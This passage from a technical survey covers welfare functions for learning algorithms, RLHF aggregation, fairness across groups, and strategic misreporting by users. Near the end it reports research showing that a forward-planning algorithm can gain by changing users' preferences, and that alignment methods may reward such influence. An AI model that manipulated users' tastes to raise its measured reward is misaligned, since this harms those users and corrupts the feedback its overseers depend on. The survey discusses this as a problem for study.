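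The earlier user gets 1/2 on average and the later user 5/8. If the same person always comes first, the gap between their totals grows by 1/8 a day and reaches 1,250 after 10,000 days. If the order is random, each person is early about half the time, and the gap after 10,000 days is typically around 29. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the gap grows with the square root of time when the order is random. When the app can influence who comes first, the expected gap stays below a fixed limit. In this two-option setting, they also give an algorithm that never lets the gap exceed 1 and still gains almost half of the extra welfare that sharing information makes possible.

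None of this helps one-off visitors, such as the warfarin patients, but a designer can still divide the burden of learning between groups. Baek and Farias treat this as a bargaining problem, in which each group's gain is how much its regret falls compared with learning on its own. They choose the learning policy that maximises the product of these gains.

Suppose two groups both need the results of 1,000 tests of a new option. Each test lowers the utility of the person tested by 0.01 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, so the groups would lose 10 and 100 if each learned alone. The policy with the smallest total loss runs all 1,000 tests on the first group. That group then gains nothing from cooperating, while the second group avoids its entire loss of 100. The bargaining solution splits the tests evenly, so the first group loses 5 less than it would alone and the second loses 50 less.

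The total cost of testing rises from 10 to 55, so a utilitarian would object. A supporter of bargaining could reply that the first group has no reason to take part in a system that uses it only as a source of information. Baek and Farias prove that policies with the lowest total regret can be arbitrarily unfair in this sense, and that choosing the fair policy causes only a limited loss.

### Learning which menu to show

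The bounds in this section are for algorithms that choose an option for people. They also apply to algorithms that offer menus, if the algorithm treats every menu as a separate option and can observe how much utility people get from it. But a list of 20 options has 1,140 possible menus of three, so with a million rounds √(KT) is about 34,000, compared with 4,500 for choosing a single option from the list.

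An algorithm can learn faster if it assumes a model of how people choose. In the multinomial logit (MNL) bandit, everyone picks an option from the menu, or nothing, according to the same Plackett–Luce model. The algorithm shows a menu repeatedly until someone picks nothing, and counts how often people picked each option before that. On average, this count equals the option's weight, exp(u/β), where u is how much more the option is worth than nothing. This holds whatever else is on the menu, so the algorithm can predict choices from all 1,140 menus by estimating only 20 weights. An optimistic version raises each estimated weight by a margin and shows the menu that then looks best.

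This shortcut works only if the population has a single type. With several types, the count for an option depends on what else is on the menu, so the algorithm can't transfer estimates from one menu to another and has to fit a mixture of types. Online shops use these models with the standard objective of maximising revenue, but a welfare objective has to include the harm when people choose badly.

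Computing time is another difficulty, because an optimistic algorithm normally recalculates the best decision in every round. Song and colleagues' programme for finding the best menu took up to 170 seconds in their tests. Dividing the rounds into stages, as Hosseini and Zhang do for matching, and recalculating once per stage would make this manageable. If each stage is twice as long as the last, a million rounds require about 20 recalculations.

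## Applying the method to language models

The standard way to train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a single reward model, which scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people pick one answer over the other. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

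People disagree about the answers, but each answer gets only one score, so fitting the scores combines people's preferences by some rule, even though nobody chooses a social welfare function.

### The voting rule inside standard training

That rule is closely related to the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, the scores rank answers in order of their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is how often it wins against a rival drawn at random from the answers in the comparisons.

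The proof is short. Let P(y, z) be the fraction of people who prefer answer y to answer z, let r(y) be y's score, and let σ be the logistic function. At the best fit, a small change to a single score can't improve the predictions. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every answer y,

average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of P(y, z)

The right side is y's Borda score. The left side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with it. Ranking answers by r therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

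The three-type population from the section on menus is an example. Type A (60%) likes proofs (x) best and the mixed style (z) second, type B (30%) likes worked examples (y) best and z second, and type C (10%) values only z. Suppose everyone picks the style they prefer, and type C tosses a coin when choosing between x and y.

| | Average utility | Borda score, all styles equally common | Borda score, 80% of answers are worked examples |
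|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| y | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| z | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

When the three styles are equally common in the data, standard training favours x, although z has a slightly higher average utility. If most of the answers are worked examples, training favours z, even though people's tastes are the same. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity a particular problem for language models, which write many near-copies of the same answer. The number of copies in the sample can affect which answer wins.

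Many developers also reduce several people's judgements of a pair of answers to a majority vote before fitting the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat by majority vote.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares standard training to letting a randomly drawn annotator decide each question. If a model chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply, everyone is as well off, on average, as they would be under that procedure. This holds if people's utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features and the questions in training are typical of those in use. The make-up of the annotator pool then plays the role of the population shares, whether or not the developer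 intended it.

### How much average welfare training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far a training method can fall short of the utilitarian optimum when people disagree. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means the method can achieve as little as half of the best achievable average utility.

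Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people's choices follow a logistic model in which β measures how consistent the choices are. Someone choosing between answers worth 0 and 1 picks the better one 73% of the time if β = 1 and 99.3% of the time if β = 5. For large β, the bounds are as follows.

| | Model can change freely | Model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Between about β and a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β |
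| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as standard training in this analysis.

Distortion rises with β because more consistent choices carry less information about how strongly people feel, as in the tutoring company's example. Suppose β is 5 and 19% of people get a utility of 1 from answer a, while the other 81% get 0.1 from answer b. Each group gets nothing from the other's answer. Answer b wins 50.5% of comparisons, so both standard training and Nash learning favour it. Its average utility is 0.081, compared with 0.19 for a.

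Nash learning from human feedback is named after the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick a lottery over answers, and the player whose answer people prefer wins. The method uses the equilibrium lottery, which no other lottery beats on average. It doesn't maximise Nash welfare, despite the shared name. In the original tutoring example, with 70% type A and 30% type B, proofs win 70% of comparisons with either other style if people choose without mistakes. Nash learning therefore always uses proofs, which gives type B nothing, so Nash welfare is zero.

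The guarantee for Nash learning follows from one inequality. If β = 5 and a person values one answer at u and another at v, their probability of picking the first minus their probability of picking the second is at most 2.5u − 0.987v. When the first answer is drawn from the equilibrium lottery and the second from the lottery with the highest average utility, people are on average at least as likely to pick the first. So 2.5 times the equilibrium lottery's average utility must be at least 0.987 times the highest average utility, which means the equilibrium lottery achieves at least 39% of the highest average.

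Standard training can do much worse when the comparisons mostly involve answers that the model being trained can't give. For example, suppose that β = 10 and a stronger model wrote answer c.

| | Share | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The majority almost always picks c over both a and b, so those comparisons reveal little about its preference for a over b. Answer b beats c 5.0% of the time, while a beats c only 3.1% of the time. If 98% of the answers in the data are c and the rest are split evenly between a and b, b gets a higher score than a. Training then moves the model towards b, which has an average utility of 0.05, instead of a, which has 0.475. Nash learning compares the available answers directly and picks a, which beats b 94% of the time.

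*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, responds to the exponential bound by defending standard training as "a decent utilitarian aligner". It analyses a version that clips the rewards to stop them from becoming too extreme. It also focuses on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the model gave before training. In the example above, this mismatch disappears if people compare only answers that the model can give. Then *a* gets the higher score and standard training finds the right answer.

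Even the best bound on distortion concerns the average over the whole population, so a small group may get far less. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses this for chatbots that know something about their users, for example from account settings. Its method, GLHF, achieves the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group on a list at once, again with one comparison per person.

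The groups may overlap, which makes the problem harder. A user who belongs to several groups can receive only one lottery, and ten groups can produce up to 1,023 combinations, too many to train for separately. The number of comparisons GLHF needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the share of the smallest group.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and used other ratings to measure welfare. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, so it got about 93% of the welfare its own best fixed lottery would give, instead of 78%. Because each group is compared only with its own best lottery, a group can have a distortion of 1 and still be much worse off than the others.

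### Training for a chosen welfare function

A developer who wants a particular welfare function can build it into the training:

1. Record which group each annotator belongs to, and fit a separate reward model for each group.
2. Put the groups' rewards on a common scale with a common zero.
3. Combine the groups' expected rewards with the chosen welfare function.
4. Train the language model to maximise the result minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

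The usual penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the new model's, the divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. For utilitarian welfare, the best model is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp[(p₁u₁(y) + … + pₙuₙ(y))/λ] / Z

where uᵢ(y) is group i's reward for the answer and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that rises with its average reward.

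The egalitarian formula is the same except that it uses weights w₁, …, wₙ, which add up to 1, in place of the shares. Only the worst-off group, or groups tied for worst-off, can have a positive weight. The correct weights minimise Z. As before, the Nash weights are proportional to each group's share divided by its expected reward.

Without a penalty, the weights in the tutoring example left two styles tied, so they didn't determine the lottery. With the penalty, only one lottery is optimal for given weights. If the chatbot starts out using each style a third of the time and λ = 0.1, the results for the original two types are as follows.

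| | x | y | z | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Utilitarian | 77% | 1% | 21% | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Nash | 42% | 14% | 44% | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Egalitarian | 25% | 30% | 45% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The egalitarian weights are 0.49 for type A and 0.51 for type B. A developer can find them as before, by repeatedly raising the weight of whichever group is worse off.

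The penalty also affects how equal the outcome is. Under the utilitarian objective, type B keeps a utility of 0.12 only because the starting model often used styles that type B likes. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.02, type B gets less than 0.001. Type B would also get less if the starting model mostly wrote proofs. Aouad and colleagues point out that the overall scale of the rewards doesn't affect which models a utilitarian can reach by varying the penalty, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

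The developer must also choose the common zero in the second step, because comparisons don't reveal it. In the table, the egalitarian model leaves type A slightly worse off than the starting model did. If the developer sets each group's zero at that group's utility under the starting model, egalitarian training instead maximises the smallest gain over the starting model, and no group ends up worse off.

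A less extreme option is to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is also equivalent to maximising a weighted average that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Raising the minimum as far as possible gives an egalitarian solution. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) applies the same idea to two groups, maximising the target population's reward while guaranteeing a minimum for a protected group.

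Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the effects for 2,387 real annotators who had compared chatbot answers. They fitted each person's preferences to that person's own choices, and measured welfare relative to picking between the two answers at random. Some people did worse than random under standard training, and some did worse even under the rule with the highest average welfare. Guaranteeing everyone at least the welfare of a random pick prevents this by definition, but it lowers average welfare. A small number of people accounted for this reduction, because protecting them restricted what the language model could do for everyone else. The welfare figures depend on a preference model with only 15 features per answer.

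### When the groups' rewards are uncertain

The formulas above assume that the developer knows each group's rewards. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* studies the case where the developer has to estimate them from a fixed set of comparisons labelled by group. The paper assumes that the groups have different preferences but that a few shared factors explain them all, so data from one group also help to estimate the others' rewards.

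The method then chooses the model with the highest welfare under cautious estimates. It doesn't use the optimistic estimates suited to algorithms that learn while serving people, because a developer with a fixed dataset can't test an overrated answer and correct the estimate. The paper proves bounds on the welfare lost for the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian objectives. These bounds hold when the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough and people answer honestly.

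One of its examples shows why the group labels matter. Half of the people value answers A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the developer pools the comparisons, every pair splits evenly, so the three answers look equally good. With group labels, the developer can tell that B is the best single answer under egalitarian or Nash welfare. But a coin toss between A and C also gives both groups an expected utility of 0.5, so preferring B to the coin toss depends on judging fairness after the draw.

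Work on welfare functions for language models predates this paper, whose first version appeared in March 2024. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues trained models to find consensus using a family of welfare functions closely related to the power means. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a mixture of reward models to the comparisons, without needing group labels, and then trains the language model for the worst-off group.

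Later researchers have focused on making such methods more practical. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* mentions Xiong and Singh's 2025 method for optimising non-linear welfare functions faster, and a method by Wang and colleagues that combines models already trained for different preferences. It also cites Xiao and colleagues' warning that the KL penalty can cause "preference collapse" even when the developer has the reward information.

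### A few models instead of one

A developer can also train several models and assign each user to one of them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, study this option for robots, and their experiments measure all three kinds of welfare. They have devices such as powered exoskeletons in mind. American regulators require software validation and clinical evaluation for medical exoskeletons, so approving a separate control programme for every user would be expensive.

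In their method, PREC, users label short clips of a robot's movement as good or bad. The algorithm first learns to describe movements from everyone's clips, without using the labels. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each user to the group whose reward model best explains their labels.
2. Refit each group's reward model to its members' labels, while giving everyone else's labels a weight of 5%.

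The small weight on outsiders keeps the reward model for a group with few members from relying on very little data. Once the groups settle, the developer trains one control programme for each.

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated robots with 30 simulated users. Each user was a formula that weighted three qualities of movement, such as stability and energy efficiency, and labelled 50 or 100 clips. The following results are averages over versions with two, three and five groups.

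| Simulated robot | Utilitarian | Worst-off 30% | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.574 | 0.785 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.165 | 0.427 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.585 | 0.753 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 | 0.481 | 0.572 |

Kim and colleagues call the middle column egalitarian welfare, but it shows the average welfare of the nine worst-off users, so the worst-off user may get much less than this average.

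When the labels contained no mistakes, the versions with three and five groups did better on all three measures than either one shared model or a separate model for each user. This mostly held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. A separate model could in principle suit each user perfectly, but 50 labels are too few to train it reliably.

Changes to the method's design affected the worst-off users more than the average. For Walker2d, removing both the shared description of movements and the 5% weight lowered the average from 0.577 to 0.482, but the figure for the worst-off 30% fell from 0.481 to 0.188. The results for Ant are less trustworthy. For the same stripped-down version, the paper reports a Nash welfare of 0.421 and an average of 0.413, but Nash welfare is a geometric mean and cannot exceed the average.

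### Whose feedback to buy

Human judgements are expensive, so developers often use a language model to predict what people would prefer. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a welfare function to decide which predictions to replace with real answers.

Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA) defines a person's utility as the accuracy of the training labels that represent them. This equals 1 minus the average squared error of the predictions, with real answers counted as having no error. Utility therefore measures how well the data represent a person, not how much that person benefits from the chatbot. The objective uses the exponent of the power means, here written ρ, and lower values give more weight to people whom the data represent badly. The developer can also give extra weight to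 a chosen group, such as the main intended users of an educational chatbot.

The value of asking a person about one comparison is roughly the expected error of the current prediction, multiplied by the person's weight and by a factor that falls as their accuracy rises. With ρ = −5 and the paper's other settings, the same improvement counts about 1.6 times as much for someone with an accuracy of 0.77 as for someone with an accuracy of 0.87.

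The developer can't know the error before asking for a comparison, so WAPA estimates it from the predictions of three other language models. Suppose the original model predicts an 80% chance that a person prefers the first answer. If the other models also predict 80%, the expected squared error is 0.16. If they predict 30%, it is 0.46, and asking for the comparison is more worthwhile.

WAPA is a greedy method that repeatedly buys the answer with the highest estimated value until the money runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that no other selection of the same size has higher estimated welfare. This holds because each answer adds a fixed amount to one person's accuracy, and each further improvement for that person is worth no more than the last. The guarantee doesn't cover true welfare. If all the language models are wrong about a person in the same way, WAPA will underestimate how much that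 person's answers would help.

The main experiments used invented people, or personas, with artificial preferences, and collected answers for 20% of the comparisons. A random tenth of the personas formed the priority group. Label accuracy for the African persona collection, in per cent, was as follows.

| | Average | Worst-represented 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers bought | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
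| Random choice | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, average accuracy | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, double weight for priority group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Doubling the priority group's weight raised accuracy for that group and lowered the average only slightly. Without a priority group, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 helped the worst-represented 10% by less than 0.3 percentage points in the four main collections, probably because a method that targets the largest errors already directs many questions to those people.

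The researchers then trained language models on the labels and tested how well they predicted preferences in new comparisons. With a double weight for the priority group and ρ = −5, WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that would have come from real answers to every comparison, compared with 50% to 59% for the best competing method. In the two collections where the researchers varied the welfare settings, the settings changed each accuracy measure by at most 0.13 percentage points for people in the training data, while WAPA's advantage over random choice was at least 0.37 points. Choosing informative questions therefore affected the trained model more than the choice of welfare function did.

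Thirteen human raters also ranked answers from four versions of the model by how well they suited the invented person. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, where 1 is best, compared with 2.75 for random choice and 2.31 for a model trained on all the real labels. That model came first in 38% of cases, compared with 27% for WAPA. The raters judged on behalf of someone described in a profile, so their rankings don't show whether real users with those preferences would be more satisfied.

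## When people misreport or change in response to the algorithm

The learning methods described so far assume that people's answers reflect what they want, apart from random error, and that what they want stays the same. Both assumptions become less likely to hold the longer people use an algorithm. Users who work out how it reacts can adjust their answers to get better results, and what it shows them can change their tastes.

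### Misreporting in the tutoring example

In the original example, type A gets utilities of 1, 0 and 0.6 from proofs (x), worked examples (y) and the mixed style (z), and type B gets 0, 1 and 0.5. The best egalitarian lottery gives both types 0.545. Suppose all type B users agree to report v instead of 0.5 for z. As long as v is above 0.4, the algorithm uses z with probability 1/(1.6 − v) and y otherwise, because this equalises the utilities the two types seem to get.

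| Type B's report for z | Lottery | Type A | Type B (true utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (sincere) | 9% y, 91% z | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 0.45 | 13% y, 87% z | 0.522 | 0.565 |
| 0.41 | 16% y, 84% z | 0.504 | 0.580 |
| 0.20 | 50% x, 50% y | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A low report makes type B look worse off than it is, so the algorithm compensates with more of B's favourite. But if the report falls below 0.4, z looks worse than a coin toss between x and y, so the algorithm drops z and type B ends up with less than if it had reported sincerely.

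Type A can use the same trick. If A reports 0.52 for z and B reports truthfully, A gets 0.59 and B gets 0.51. If A reports 0.52 and B reports 0.45, the algorithm drops z and both types get 0.5.

Under utilitarian welfare, type B has the opposite incentive. If everyone reports sincerely, the algorithm picks x, which gives B a utility of 0. If B reports a utility above about 0.933 for z, the reported average for z rises above 0.7 and the algorithm picks z instead. This raises B's utility to 0.5 but lowers the true average from 0.70 to 0.57. If reports had no upper limit, B could get y by reporting a utility of 2.4 for it.

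Under Nash welfare, type B can't gain by misreporting, provided that reported utilities can't be negative. In the check for Nash lotteries described earlier, x can't score above 1. Its score is at least 0.7 divided by A's utility, so A gets at least 0.7 whatever B reports. When everyone is sincere, A gets exactly 0.7 and B gets 0.375, which is the most B can get from any lottery that gives A at least 0.7. Type A, however, can gain a little by reporting 0.52 for z, which raises its own utility from 0.70 to 0.75 and lowers B's from 0.375 to 0.31.

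### What one person can gain

These calculations assume that all users of a type misreport together. Suppose there are 3,000 type B users and the egalitarian algorithm averages their reports. One person who reports 0.45 instead of 0.5 gains about seven millionths of a unit of utility. Under utilitarian welfare, about 87% of type B users would have to report the maximum value for z to change the decision.

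The protection disappears if the algorithm treats every distinct report as a separate type. Egalitarian welfare ignores each type's share of the population, so one person who reports 0.45 could then shift the lottery as far as everyone of type B together. A designer should therefore average reports within groups before looking for the worst-off, although this can hide someone who really is worse off than the rest of their group.

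Personalised systems also give individuals more reason to misreport, because each person's answers mainly affect what that person sees.

### Evidence that people steer recommendations

Researchers disagree about how common strategic behaviour is. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users of recommendation systems will not act strategically, and that any manipulation will be limited and often cooperative, such as promoting a favourite creator.

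Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, used a music player they had built to test whether people change their behaviour when told how an algorithm will use it. They analysed data from 657 of the 750 people they recruited. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from better or worse recommendations. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, and the second group 6.4.

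The instructions about listening time didn't mention likes, yet people who received them still used likes and dislikes less than people who received no information. This suggests that participants weren't simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers promised half of the participants personal recommendations at the end. This half gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped more songs within the first five seconds and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to train the algorithm.

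In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real platforms. Some ignored songs they enjoyed so that they wouldn't hear too many similar ones, and others clicked "like" on songs they disliked to get more of a genre. The figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied widely across ten attempts. The experiment also told people what the algorithm tracked, while users of real platforms have to guess.

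Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata found that nearly 60% of the people they surveyed online actively shaped their TikTok feeds (*Recommending to Strategic Users*, 2023). They also modelled what happens when a platform takes a new user's first choices at face value. Everyone in the model usually enjoys mainstream videos, but the majority and the minority each also have their own kind of content. Minority users watch all the minority content they see, including videos they don't like, and skip mainstream videos they would enjoy, so that the platform won't mistake them for majority users.

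When minority users exaggerate, the platform comes to expect extreme behaviour from them, so a member of the group who behaves naturally is less likely to get the right recommendations. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, each member would do at least as well if the others in the group stopped exaggerating.

The data then make the population look more divided than it is. In the tutoring example, type B users who avoided the mixed style to make their type clear would seem to place almost no value on it. An egalitarian algorithm would then replace the mixed style with a coin toss between x and y, leaving both types worse off.

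Haupt and colleagues suggest three remedies. A platform can assume that minorities are somewhat larger than they appear in the data, so that weaker signals are enough. It can promise to ignore views of mainstream content. Or it can more carefully choose the first items it shows, so that users reveal their type without giving up things they like.

Strategic behaviour can help both users and the platform. In an example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), both do better when users avoid clicking on a few comedy videos they enjoy, because those clicks would mislead the platform about the rest of their tastes. A designer who wants to know what people enjoy still can't conclude from the missing clicks that users dislike those videos.

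### What honest answers cost in welfare

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Such rules are rare, and *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences* (2013) restates two classic results that limit them when people report rankings. If a strategyproof rule involves no chance and at least three options can win, one fixed person must decide the outcome. If it uses chance, it must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on one person's ranking or chooses between two fixed options.

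A random dictatorship, for example, picks a person at random and uses their favourite option. In the tutoring example, this gives the same 70/30 split between x and y as the equal-influence rule of Caiata and colleagues. It never uses the compromise z, because z is nobody's favourite.

| | Best possible | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian welfare | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Nash welfare | 0.58 | 0.54 |
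| Egalitarian welfare | 0.545 | 0.30 |

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studied the same trade-off for training on people's comparisons. In one example, two people judge answers that have two features. The first person cares only about the first feature, and the second person only about the second. Answer a scores 1/2 on both features, while answer b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. The total utility is 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so a utilitarian method chooses a. If the first person pretends to dislike the second feature, the reported total for a falls to 1/2, below b's 3/4. The method then chooses b, and the first person's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

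The researchers show that methods that optimise for the worst-off person can also be manipulated. They also prove that when k people give feedback, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best average welfare, however much data it has. With ten people, the worst case is a tenth, which happens when nine people want the opposite of what the deciding person wants, or when the two fixed options are almost worthless to everyone.

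One method leaves people a small incentive to misreport. It estimates how much weight each person gives to every feature, takes the median weight for each feature and then chooses cautiously to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. Someone whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. The possible gain from misreporting shrinks as each person makes more comparisons, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof requires a model that can adjust every feature independently.

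It also relies on the median being close to the average when there are many people, which fails if a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. In the tutoring company's example, the median change from the new style was a gain of 3, but the average was a loss of 0.2.

More rules are strategyproof when each question has only two possible answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that choosing a model's answer to each question by vote then gives no one a reason to lie, because the vote counts only which answer people prefer, not how strongly. In their theoretical model, standard training works like such a vote if people never make mistakes. If their choices are noisy, however, people can gain influence by exaggerating. Someone who would sincerely pick an answer 73% of the time can more than double their influence on that question by picking it every time.

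Counting only the direction of people's preferences, and not their strength, loses more welfare in some populations than in others. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best average welfare when a few people feel very strongly and most people mildly disagree. In their data on kidney allocation, food donation, chatbot answers and trolley problems, this pattern didn't arise and the loss was limited.

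The result for standard training doesn't cover a chatbot that always gives its highest-scoring answer. As Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out, the Borda rule behind those scores rewards misreporting. In the three-type example from the section on language models, x had a slightly higher Borda score than z. If more than half of type B claimed to prefer z to their real favourite y, z would overtake x and type B would get a utility of 0.5 instead of 0. Average utility would also rise from 0.60 to 0.61, so misreporting doesn't always lower welfare.

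### Payments and later checks

Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile when the algorithm maximises total utility. Under the best-known scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, people pay for the loss that their reports cause to others. Suppose the 30% who are type B make the algorithm switch from x to z by overstating how much they value z. They gain 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 in total, while type A loses 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Charging type B 0.28 would leave them worse off than if they had reported honestly.

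This doesn't extend to the other welfare functions. According to *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013), Roberts' theorem implies that, for general preferences and under some conditions, a rule that keeps people honest can exactly maximise only a weighted sum of utilities, even if it uses payments. A designer who chooses Nash or egalitarian welfare therefore has to accept some risk of manipulation or restrict the preferences that people can report.

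Repeated interaction offers another way to discourage lying when answers can later be checked against the truth. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers drivers who tell a navigation service whether a road is congested. Road sensors later reveal the truth, and the service gives more weight to drivers who were accurate. Hao and Duan prove that drivers then have no reason to lie, and that regret grows only as √T over T rounds. If the service takes the median report instead, regret grows in proportion to T, because the median doesn't give more weight to the most accurate driver.

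This method doesn't work for tastes, because nobody can later verify that a student really prefers proofs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions peer prediction, an older family of methods that can use payments to elicit honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives less weight to users who often prefer the worse one. This can catch careless ratings, but it may also underweight people with unusual tastes.

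### People who are still learning what they like

Even sincere choices can be poor evidence of preferences if people haven't yet found out what suits them. A new student might try each of three teaching styles twice out of curiosity. An algorithm that treats these six choices as settled preferences would infer that the student is indifferent between the styles.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that helps a person choose among options whose value the person is still discovering. The robot sees what the person chooses but not how well it turns out. Chan and colleagues find that people who do better alone don't necessarily do better with the robot's help, because that help also depends on how much the robot can learn from their choices.

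For example, a student might repeat a style after a good lesson and switch after a bad one. This isn't the best way to learn alone, because one unlucky lesson can make the student drop a good style, but it lets the algorithm infer from each choice how the last lesson went. A more careful student, who weighs up all past lessons, might make the same choice after either result, so the algorithm would learn less from that choice. A designer can reduce this problem by asking how useful each lesson was and by giving less weight to a new user's first choices.

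### Tastes that the algorithm shapes

An algorithm can also change what people want. In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (2022), Agarwal and Brown model a person who repeatedly picks one item from a menu. The chance of picking an item depends on the scores of all the items on the menu, which depend on the person's past picks.

Suppose a style's score is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the fraction of past lessons in which the student picked it. Two students start with identical tastes, but the app mostly offers proofs to one and worked examples to the other. After ten lessons, the first has picked proofs nine times and the second once. If both now see a menu of proofs and worked examples, the first picks proofs 83% of the time and the second 17%. A learning algorithm would assign them to different types, even though the app created the difference.

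In this model, people make their own choices from the recommender's menus, so the recommender may be unable to produce some patterns of taste. Its effects on taste may also fade. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023) allows other rules for how the memory of past choices changes. If recent choices count for more, new menus can reverse old habits faster.

### Which preferences should count

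If an algorithm changes someone's preferences, the designer has to decide whether to judge the result by the old preferences or the new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models this problem, and in its model the same event can have different values under different preferences.

Suppose that a month of only proofs would give a type B student type A's preferences, while the mixed style would leave the student's preferences unchanged. The student's total utility over a year then depends on which preferences we use to measure it.

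| Standard | Mixed style all year | Proofs all year |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences (type B) | 6 | 0 |
| Preferences held at the time | 6 | 11 |
| New preferences (type A) | 7.2 | 12 |

An algorithm that plans ahead and learns from current feedback maximises the middle row, so it has an incentive to change the student. The same paper shows that existing alignment methods may systematically reward this kind of questionable influence.

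No choice among these welfare functions protects users from having their preferences changed. If the algorithm turned every type B user into type A, proofs would give everyone a utility of 1, and utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare would all be at their maximum. The conflict would appear to be resolved because the algorithm had removed the minority's tastes.

Judging by the original preferences rules this out, but it would also count against a good teacher whose students come to enjoy something they once avoided. Judging by the new preferences would count in the teacher's favour, but also in favour of any successful manipulation. A cautious designer could require a change to look good by both standards, a test that proofs fail here. The designer could also compare the new preferences with those the student would have developed without the algorithm, which can be estimated for a group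 by experiment.

### Checking for both problems

If a designer asks the same people the same question twice, random errors should cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people say twice whether they prefer proofs or worked examples, and 180 change their answer. If their tastes are stable and the changes are random errors, about 90 should switch in each direction. A split of 120 to 60 would be very unlikely by chance, so it suggests that tastes or reporting strategies have shifted.

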